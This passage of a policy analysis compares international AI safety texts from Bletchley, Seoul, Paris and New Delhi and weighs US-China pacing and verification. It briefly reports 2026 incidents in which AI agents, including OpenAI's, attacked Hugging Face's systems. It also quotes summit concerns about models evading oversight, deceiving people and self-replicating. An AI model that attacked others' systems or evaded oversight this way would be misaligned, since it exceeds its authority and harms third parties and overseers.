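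It is unclear why China would agree to this. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) predict that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States will need a threat, which they call throttling, to get a mutual deal. The United States could instead offer chips in return for safety commitments, but Singer rejects that as firmly as Amodei does. Without chips, the main thing left to offer China is American restraint, which might be valuable to a country that is behind, but not if the deal requires it to remain there.

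El Financiero judged in October that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to slow down. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Each government could be waiting for the other to slow down first, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict.

### Whether the leading bloc could act alone

Most of the alarming events of 2026 did not involve China. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. American rules could have applied to both firms without another country's agreement. If the most capable systems are also the most likely to escape control, the blocs resemble the unequal pair in the model (16 percent and 4 percent), and a deep agreement among American developers is the better choice for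 now.

These incidents are weaker evidence about Chinese developers, though. The public knows about them because the American companies disclosed them and outside investigators examined the largest one. A lack of similar reports from Chinese laboratories could mean that their agents are less capable, or that the laboratories are more careful or publish less. If Chinese models follow about six months behind, the blocs may not remain so unequal.

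Some writers also dispute the assumption that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed if the Americans slowed. If Chinese companies advance largely by learning from American models, slower American progress would leave them with less to learn from. mtslive's *America First* concludes that pacing American models might be nearly enough to slow progress worldwide, without a treaty, but calls this speculation and not especially well-grounded. Nobody has yet measured how much of each new non-American model derives from American ones, which would help test the claim.

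ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt techniques that American companies have already proved, acquire the same training material more cheaply and sometimes benefit from espionage. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

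ChinaTalk then examines two ways of slowing down. Washington could limit the computing power that companies use, or their use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it. Each further gain in capability needs several times more computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers loses less ground than one might expect. Or companies could test finished models for longer before releasing them. If they held each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

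This is the most serious answer to the fear of being overtaken, but it answers only part of the coverage argument. A country can keep its lead and its rival's models can still become dangerous later. If American restraint also slows China, the joint risk in the model falls to 11.7 percent, the lowest of any case in the table, but B still accounts for most of the remaining risk. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that delaying release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside a company. Goldstein and Salib note that the recent incidents involved unreleased models, so longer waits before release would not have prevented them.

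Others still think a slowdown by one side would fail. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for general readers, explains the game theory behind that view and then discusses ways to check what each side does. The disagreement is mainly about how fast Chinese developers could move without American models to follow. The 13-to-14-month figure is an estimate of something that has not happened.

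### Compliance and verification

China's signature does not guarantee that China will change anything, as Liz Truss argued in 2023. In the two-bloc model, suppose both sides sign an agreement meant to lower each side's risk to 7 percent, but B ignores it and stays at 10 percent. The joint risk is then 16.3 percent, higher than the 13.6 percent that A could have achieved with a deep agreement of its own.

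How much A must trust B for the broad agreement to be better depends on how B would react to being left out. If B's risk would stay at 10 percent, the broad agreement is better only if A is at least 97 percent sure that B will comply. If B's risk would rise to 12 percent if it were excluded, and to 11 percent if it joined and cheated, A needs to be only 46 percent sure. Someone who distrusts Beijing can therefore still favour a joint agreement if they are worried enough about an unrestrained competitor.

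Past cooperation with China gives some support to the distrust. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall in 2023 that American diplomats often complain that China keeps subordinating shared problems, such as climate change and space debris, to the rivalry, while they try to keep the two separate. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite bad relations. That treaty shows that rivals can pursue a common interest, but it mainly kept other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the rivals themselves. The INF missile treaty is a closer precedent, because each side gave up its own weapons and let the other's inspectors watch.

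Inspectors need something definite to check. They could, in principle, find out whether a company trained a model above a stated size without testing it, but they could never establish whether a country had developed AI "responsibly". A text vague enough to satisfy everyone is therefore nearly impossible to verify, and making it vaguer to bring in a distrusted party removes the means of checking whether that party complies.

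Amodei's outside evaluators are meant to make promises checkable. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. The arrangement covers companies that invite them in. Extending it to China would require each government to trust people inside the other's laboratories, where they might see trade secrets or military work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification technology now, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, although they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would also extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, but Beijing might well see that as a reason to doubt the offer.

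Some signs suggest that Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Similar tests would make it easier to agree on what to measure, but outsiders could not learn from them what a Chinese company would do with a model that failed.

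### The objection that China had no part in the rules

Many Chinese writers argue for inclusion on grounds of legitimacy. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, Li and Li (2024) discuss China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes formed around the Seoul summit and from a Western-led treaty on AI. They attribute the absence to China's wish to keep its distance from Western efforts to set the world's norms while those norms were still forming, rather than to indifference to safety. They say China now makes international rules as well as following them, and insist that nobody may exclude it from making the rules for AI. They wrote for a think tank run by China Daily, but the views are their own.

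Part of this is a claim about fairness, which does not depend on whether China's participation makes anyone safer. The other part is a prediction that China will resist rules that others wrote, much as participants in GovAI's workshop had expected. The response to Amodei's essay suggests that this resistance is real. Alberto quotes Global Times as accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei did propose coordinating with China, but as his third step, after the democracies had set their own standards and while controls on chips continued.

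Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had taken the opposing view in May, arguing that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. On that view, one purpose of staying ahead is to write the rules before China joins. A Chinese official who reads both documents could reasonably conclude that China would later be invited to accept a finished framework.

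The legitimacy argument also applies to countries other than China. Li and Li point to a 2024 declaration from Shanghai that favours the United Nations as the main forum and a larger voice for developing countries. The Toda Peace Institute similarly argues that if the dangers are as large as Amodei's essay says, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and a body with wider legitimacy to have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

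Such a body would have enormous breadth, but governments would first have to agree on what it may restrict. Li and Li cite the support of over 140 countries for a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution as a sign of what the United Nations can do. That resolution was about cooperation and helping countries build AI capacity, which most governments want anyway. Support for it is weak evidence that many of them, or China, would accept an international limit on their own most capable models.

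## Bletchley and Seoul: texts with and without China's signature

If China's presence makes agreements shallower, the texts it did not sign should require more of governments than the one it signed. The first two summits allow a rough check, because in less than seven months many of the same governments produced five texts on the same subject, and China endorsed only one.

| Text | Date | Parties | China |
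|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed it |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and AI companies | Not a party |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not at the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Not at the session |
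| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

### What China agreed to at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes the danger more strongly than any of the four later texts. The governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that pursue something their developers did not want and are hard to stop. Sunak had pressed other governments to accept the word "catastrophic", and China evidently did not object strongly enough to keep it out.

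The governments' plan for dealing with this danger was much weaker. They would identify the risks they all worried about and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They would also build "respective risk-based policies across our countries", which means that each government writes its own. The same sentence adds that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears twice in the text. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears five times. In one passage governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which qualifies only the verb that would impose a burden on them.

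The declaration's firmest language on safety is about companies. It says developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, and governments "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit their models for safety testing. This is a generous reading, since no government undertook to test a model or to require a company to have one tested. The only item with a date was the hope of meeting again in 2024.

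The Bletchley Declaration has almost no depth, because it left everything to each country and a government could endorse it without changing anything at home. But it did set down the common view of the risks that Sunak had asked for. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, found it heartening that countries from Kenya to the United States to China had agreed on so much, though he added in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He hoped the Seoul summit would agree on standards and monitoring, and decide which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

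The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists more ambitious policies that participants raised over the two days. One was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. This presumption might apply once a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds, which would act as "gates" before release. Other proposals were to turn voluntary commitments into law, let governments test models during training, and limit how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. Participants agreed to return to these subjects in South Korea and France. The summary does not record who proposed or resisted each idea, so it cannot show whether China was the obstacle.

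### The testing statement of the following day

The smaller group that met on 2 November consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Executives from ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined them. None of the companies was Chinese. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which records the outcome, addresses some of the matters that the Bletchley Declaration leaves to each country.

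The main addition is external evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities. Governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where companies would release the model, and to look into lending one another staff. They also planned to work towards common testing methods and, "in due course", common standards.

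The testing statement is deeper than the Bletchley Declaration because it attaches a specific activity to a specific moment in a model's life, but it still gives governments plenty of discretion. They invest in testing "depending on their circumstances" and share results only where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". In several places they only "will plan to" act, so a government that made a plan and then dropped it would arguably have complied. The statement also recognises an increasing role for governments in testing, which is less than a commitment to test. The chair's summary says these countries "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, so anyone who read only the summary would think they had promised more than they did.

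The statement's form also matters. It is a chair's statement, meaning that Britain, as host, recorded what the participants had acknowledged and announced.

The burden also falls unevenly. The evaluation provision applies to models developed within a country, so it requires nothing of a government without a frontier developer. Most of the companies at the summit were American. Britain and the United States, which had more at stake, both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, so part of the agreement recorded what its most important parties already planned to do.

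The wording of the testing plan would have been awkward with China as a party. The tests were to cover risks to national security, a term absent from the Bletchley Declaration, and governments were to collaborate with others that had "aligned interests". The UK government's summary says the participants agreed to the plan "in recognition of their existing close partnership". It is not clear that anyone offered China the chance to join. According to CSIS, the hosts of both summits invited China only to the ministers' meeting, but Reuters had reported that China took part in the leaders' meeting at Bletchley. On either account, the hosts seem to have designed the plan for governments that already trusted one another.

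### What the leaders did at Seoul

The Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024 with an online leaders' meeting chaired by Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. The ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement also adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and the summit's other two texts.

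The Seoul Declaration offers little evidence that a small group of friendly governments naturally writes deep agreements. It names no dangerous capability and sets no deadline. Its nine paragraphs cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, and the leaders "note" the promises that companies had made without adding a rule of their own.

The leaders at Seoul agreed more readily on values. The Seoul Declaration calls for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The Bletchley Declaration, which China accepted, also refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms but does not mention democracy. The Seoul Declaration also supports a code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 created without China. Beijing would probably have objected to at least one of these Seoul passages. But neither passage requires a government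 to do anything about a dangerous model, so leaving China out made the text friendlier to democracies without making it much deeper.

The annex, called the Seoul Statement of Intent, is more practical. In it the leaders set out how public bodies that study AI safety might work together. They could share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents, create tests jointly and build common technical resources. The leaders wrote only that these steps "may" be taken, and they qualified three of the items with some form of "as appropriate". They also wanted a network "among key partners", which they later created and which a later section covers. They listed "appropriate research security practices" as well, which presumably include keeping sensitive work away from rivals. That would fit Viscount Camrose's promise to keep technical innovations for allies.

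Some critics thought the Seoul summit had drifted from its subject, and CSIS found some merit in the complaint that adding other topics had diluted what made Bletchley unusual. Yoon had announced the wider agenda in his opening speech. This was a kind of dilution, and it came from a host friendly to the United States, in a session that China did not attend.

### What the ministers added

Ministers met in Seoul the next day, and 27 countries and the EU adopted the Ministerial Statement. It is the best comparison for the Bletchley Declaration because the two texts had nearly the same number of signatories. The table covers the points that matter most for catastrophic risk.

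| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, with China | Seoul Ministerial Statement, without China |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" |
| Misuse | Concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Evading human oversight, deceiving people, replicating without permission |
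| External evaluation | No role for governments | Governments have an "increasing role in promoting" it |
| Next step | Meet again in 2024 | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the French summit |

On most rows the Seoul ministers were more specific. Governments at Bletchley had worried about biotechnology in general, while the ministers at Seoul described a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also said that a model outside human control might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human approval. A laboratory can design a test for each of these more easily than for "issues of control", which it would have to define first.

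The exception is the scale of the harm. The word "catastrophic" appears in the text that China signed, but not in the Bletchley testing statement or any of the three Seoul texts. The word requires nothing of anyone, so its use isn't evidence that China's presence made governments more serious. The Seoul ministers' statement uses the milder word "severe", but it gives examples and a plan to work out which risks count as severe. The milder word still has a drawback, because a risk can be severe without threatening a large part of the world, and a threshold set for severe risks may not be the right one for preventing a catastrophe.

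None of the Seoul texts mentions cybersecurity, an odder omission because governments at Bletchley had named it as one of two areas of special concern. An AI-run attack on another company's computers, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, would fit the Seoul ministers' description only if it counts as evasion of human oversight. China cannot have removed the subject from the leaders' texts, since it was not at their session, and it had accepted the subject at Bletchley.

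The provision on external evaluation shows how language can spread from a small group to a larger one. In November 2023, eleven parties recognised their role in "seeing that" outsiders evaluate frontier models. By May 2024, 28 parties recognised a role in "promoting" such evaluations, among them India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, none of which had backed the testing statement. But the provision had become weaker. Promoting an evaluation is easier than seeing that it happens, and the ministers also limited the provision to models that "could pose severe risks" and left out the requirement to test both before and after release. This is a little like the small start that Downs and colleagues favoured, but the newcomers accepted weaker terms than the original ones.

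The most ambitious passage concerns the severe-risk threshold, the point at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. The idea came from the "gates" that participants had discussed at Bletchley. The ministers planned to identify such thresholds together with companies, researchers and civil-society groups, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. They did not commit to a threshold, and no government agreed in advance to accept one or to act if a model crossed it.

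Official descriptions made the Seoul statement sound firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024), published in The Independent, went further and said that countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the statement "lacked specificity". All three descriptions are understandable, because the statement is vague compared with a treaty but quite specific compared with the Bletchley Declaration. Unlike the declaration, it includes a plan with a date, so a failure to carry it out would be visible.

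The ministers gave six paragraphs to safety and seven to innovation and inclusivity. This partly reflects the interests of the host, South Korea, which makes computer chips. *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), a Yonhap report carried by the Philippine News Agency, notes that the statement includes the country's vision for low-power AI chips. The passages on education, capacity-building and the digital divide would suit many developing countries, and China as well, but China did not sign the statement.

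### Two groups of almost the same size

The EU and 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU and 27 countries endorsed the Ministerial Statement. Twenty-five countries endorsed both. China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed only the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the Ministerial Statement without having endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, though New Zealand joined the latter in October 2024. Ireland's absence changes little, because the EU took part on behalf of its members.

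The number of signatories hardly changed between Bletchley and Seoul, but losing China, a rival AI power, as a signatory sharply reduced both breadth and coverage. The Seoul Ministerial Statement applies to models developed in the signatories' own jurisdictions, so it does not cover developers based in China.

The Ministerial Statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, although nearly the same parties joined both. It is also more specific on dangerous capabilities than the declaration that eleven parties had adopted the day before. The need for many governments to agree therefore isn't the only thing that limits the depth of these texts.

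The lack of China's signature may not explain the difference between the two texts. Ministers at Seoul could draw on another six months of work, including an interim scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and could borrow from the testing statement. China also attended on the day and may have influenced the draft before declining to sign it. A later section weighs these explanations.

### China's missing signature

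Official lists show that China almost certainly attended the ministers' session and did not sign. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names 19 governments among the main participants, and only China is missing from the list of those that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reports that China was present but "not part of the agreements".

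The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, however, reports that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The official lists are better evidence, and this account may have confused the government with Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that signed a separate set of commitments at the summit.

Brazil and Ireland are not on the Japanese list of participants and may not have attended. Their absence would not fully explain why they did not sign, because nine other countries missing from the list, including Italy, Kenya and Mexico, adopted the statement. A government could evidently sign without sending a minister to Seoul. This makes China's decision not to sign look more deliberate, since its officials were there.

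Neither Beijing nor the two host governments appear to have explained the decision. In its press release, the UK government said only that China joined the discussion on safety and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement". Yang's China Daily article, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (2024), mentioned Zhipu's commitments but not that the Chinese government had stayed out of the ministers' statement. The title of Trivium China's *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024) shows that analysts noticed at the time.

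Without a stated reason, it is only possible to check which explanations fit the texts. The ministers did not repeat the phrase "democratic values" from the leaders' declaration, though it might seem an obvious explanation. They did refer to human rights, as the governments at Bletchley had, but the ministers' reference to human rights law is a little more definite.

Chinese officials and scientists had already discussed these dangers publicly. Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). In March, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines, including autonomous replication, deception and help with weapons. These closely resemble the capabilities that the ministers named two months later. Brian Tse, the head of the Beijing-based Concordia AI,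 spoke in the ministers' session. In the remarks that Concordia AI published, he asked governments to agree on concrete red lines, test continuously for signs that a model was approaching one, and prepare joint responses in case it did. This went further than the statement that his government then declined to sign, but Tse was representing civil society and did not speak for Beijing.

China was also familiar with the idea that officials should examine a model before its release. Its regulators already require access to a public chatbot before it launches, and 238 generative AI systems went through registration in 2024. The regulators test mainly for banned political content, discrimination and similar concerns. External evaluation for biological weapons or loss of control would have been new, but China already had a similar kind of system, and it is hard to believe that it could not have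 accepted "promoting" such evaluation.

China may have objected more to the statement's origin than to its content. The ministers presented it as building on priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, in a meeting without China. They also gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes, which China did not have at national level. Participants in GovAI's workshop had expected such reluctance. At the United Nations, where China has full standing, it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, which gives the idea some support. But this remains a guess, and a more ordinary explanation would fit the record equally well, such as a delegation without authority to sign.

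This refusal is easy to confuse with another in Seoul, at a September 2024 summit on military AI that was not part of the AI summit series. Governments there agreed in a non-binding declaration that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, but China did not sign, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. Two months later, China agreed with the United States that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. China's failure to sign a joint text is therefore not good evidence that it rejects what the text contains.

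### What governments did afterwards

The governments at Bletchley promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and this part of their agenda has the clearest result. According to the British chair, all the countries in attendance welcomed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. The interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers, so people working in China took part. A broad group did produce the report, though it describes risks and obliges nobody to reduce them.

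It is harder to tell whether the promise of "respective" policies changed anything. In July 2024 a major meeting of the Chinese Communist Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". In September a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covered biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. Local governments in Beijing and Shanghai set up bodies that resemble AI safety institutes. All this fits the declaration, but China might well have done it anyway, and the declaration is too general for anyone to show otherwise. Britain also got some of the continued engagement it had hoped for. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, the two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May, a year after the Seoul summit, and the head of arms control at the foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

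The narrower testing statement produced more visible work. Britain's institute was meant to be ready to assess the next generation of models, and it later published tests with its American counterpart, including the assessment of Kimi K3. Neither institute needed China's signature for this work. They could measure the model's capabilities but had no say over whether its developer released it or improved its safeguards.

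The threshold proposals fared worst. The Seoul ministers do not appear to have published any joint proposal before the French summit opened in February 2025, and the plan produced no common government threshold for severe risk. China had not signed the Ministerial Statement, so it could not have blocked the follow-up by withholding its signature. The 27 countries and the EU that did sign could have agreed on a threshold among themselves if they had wanted to.

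A version for companies survived. On the first day at Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and to check whether its models have crossed them. The companies also promised not to develop or release a system if they could not reduce its risks enough, and to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit.

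These commitments are voluntary, but on paper they are deeper than anything the governments accepted. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models that Britain's institute would later test. Zhipu agreed to define intolerable risks a day before the Chinese government declined to help define severe ones. Tencent attended the ministers' session but was not among the 16 signatories.

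Thresholds that companies set for themselves do not replace a common one. Two developers can set different thresholds for the same danger and both keep their word, and a company under pressure from a competitor can change its own. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Computer Weekly at the time that it was "vital to get international agreement" on where AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed separate domestic safety commitments. Concordia AI notes that these overlap with international priorities, such as research on frontier safety, but include no dates for implementation.

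## Paris and New Delhi: broad texts with little on safety

The Seoul ministers had hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds ready for the French summit, but the statement governments endorsed in Paris on 11 February 2025 does not mention thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later all three endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contains even less about dangerous AI.

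France named its meeting the AI Action Summit, invited India to co-chair it and made it much larger than the earlier ones. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS thinks the size made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investment, which the government put at more than €109 billion.

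### What the Paris Statement contains

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet has six paragraphs. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the word "risks" appears once, where the signatories promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" (roughly, the danger of AI spreading false or misleading content). The words "frontier", "severe" and "catastrophic" do not appear. The statement also does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although governments had named each of these in at least one earlier summit text.

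The paragraph on safety is three sentences long. In the first, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which only acknowledges that the commitments exist. They could have said more, because the companies that made promises in Seoul were due to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. CSIS reports that many had done so, but that none presented its framework at the event. The third sentence contains the promise about information integrity and another to continue work on transparency.

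The word "safety" appears four times in the statement, but the signatories never connect it to a particular danger. CSIS slightly overstates the change when it writes that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

Most of the text concerns access to AI and its effects on society. The more definite items are these:

- **Public-interest AI.** A group of founding members launched a platform and incubator to support publicly useful AI projects with data, computing power, training and money. A footnote in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the French presidency's copy, names nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile.
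- **Energy.** Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency.
- **Labour.** They supported a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs, training and working conditions.
- **The United Nations.** They reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

These items are more specific than the paragraph on safety, but they require little of most signatories. Only the founding members launched the platform, and the UN bodies came from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly had already adopted. Governments kept the UN promise when a later General Assembly resolution created both the panel and the dialogue, according to DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a digital policy research group. The Paris Statement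 therefore had some practical content, but almost none of it dealt with catastrophic risk.

### How the Paris text changed

The safety passage was already thin in drafts written before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and reported that it "barely mentions AI risks". On 4 February, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) described further cuts to the organisers' ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. The newer drafts also gave the United Nations a larger place and the OECD a smaller one.

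The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version that EU governments received on 7 February, three days before the summit. Its paragraph on safety is identical to the one in the final statement. Most of the later changes were clerical, such as replacing "XX countries" with "over 100 countries" and adding a footnote listing the founding members.

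One sentence did change in substance. In the draft of 7 February, the governments had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums that examine the subject. The mapping was part of the summit's preparation. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group they co-chaired, in which 29 states, international organisations, technology companies and civil-society groups met for seven months to find points of agreement and draw up a "cartography" of the field. Removing the mention of that work made the text on governance vaguer, but it took away little depth, because the earlier sentence did not oblige anyone to act on the map.

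The Élysée's list of signatories has 58 country entries, but two of them are Estonia. The Canadian copy lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 different countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list also includes bodies that are not governments, such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

Vice-President JD Vance, speaking for the United States, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety (*Read*, The Spectator's transcript of his speech). According to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), Vance feared that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", wanted AI to remain free from ideological bias, and said that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. He also complained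 that European rules on privacy and online content imposed heavy costs on smaller companies.

Vance also warned other countries against technology from authoritarian regimes. He said that partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but Hallam took him to mean it. China signed the joint statement the same day.

These remarks set out an approach to AI without going through the statement's wording. The fear of excessive regulation fits the text poorly, because the Paris Statement regulates nothing. Other reported objections fit better. According to CSIS, the United States disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, cites a report in The Times that Washington had stipulated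 that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that report is right, the organisers rejected much of the request, since the final text covers energy and sustainability and refers to the United Nations, though it does not mention existential risk.

Britain gave a nearly opposite reason. On the day, a spokesman for the prime minister said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) also reports that he denied Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US."

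Ministers later repeated the explanation in almost the same words. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would suggest amendments to the declaration. Vallance (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* with the same two reasons and did not mention amendments. In July, Twycross (2025) wrote to another peer that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Neither minister said what wording Britain would have preferred.

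The British complaint describes the text accurately. The Paris Statement contains nothing on national security, and its passage on governance mostly refers to discussions elsewhere. A footnote in the French and EU copies limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but this does not seem to explain the gap. The footnote presents the limit as the practice of earlier summits, and the Seoul ministers had still described how a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, so a concern with security was consistent with its wider policy.

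Some observers doubted that this was the whole reason. *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) mentioned speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with the United States. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested, more charitably, that Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal damaged that legacy (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025).

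It would have been hard to revise the statement to satisfy both Britain and the United States. A clearer plan for global governance might have satisfied Britain but would have made the statement less acceptable to the United States. Cutting the passages on the United Nations would have had the opposite effect.

Many people outside government disliked the text for what it left out. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, called it extremely vague and asked countries not to sign. Its co-founder Max Tegmark described ambiguous pledges as "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration", according to the Deccan Herald. Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the United Nations and other existing bodies.

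### What the New Delhi Declaration contains

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Its declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras". The table uses the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Pillar | What governments recognise or take note of |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
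| Economic growth and social good | A "commons" for copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Secure and trusted AI | A "commons" of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons about AI adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
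| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

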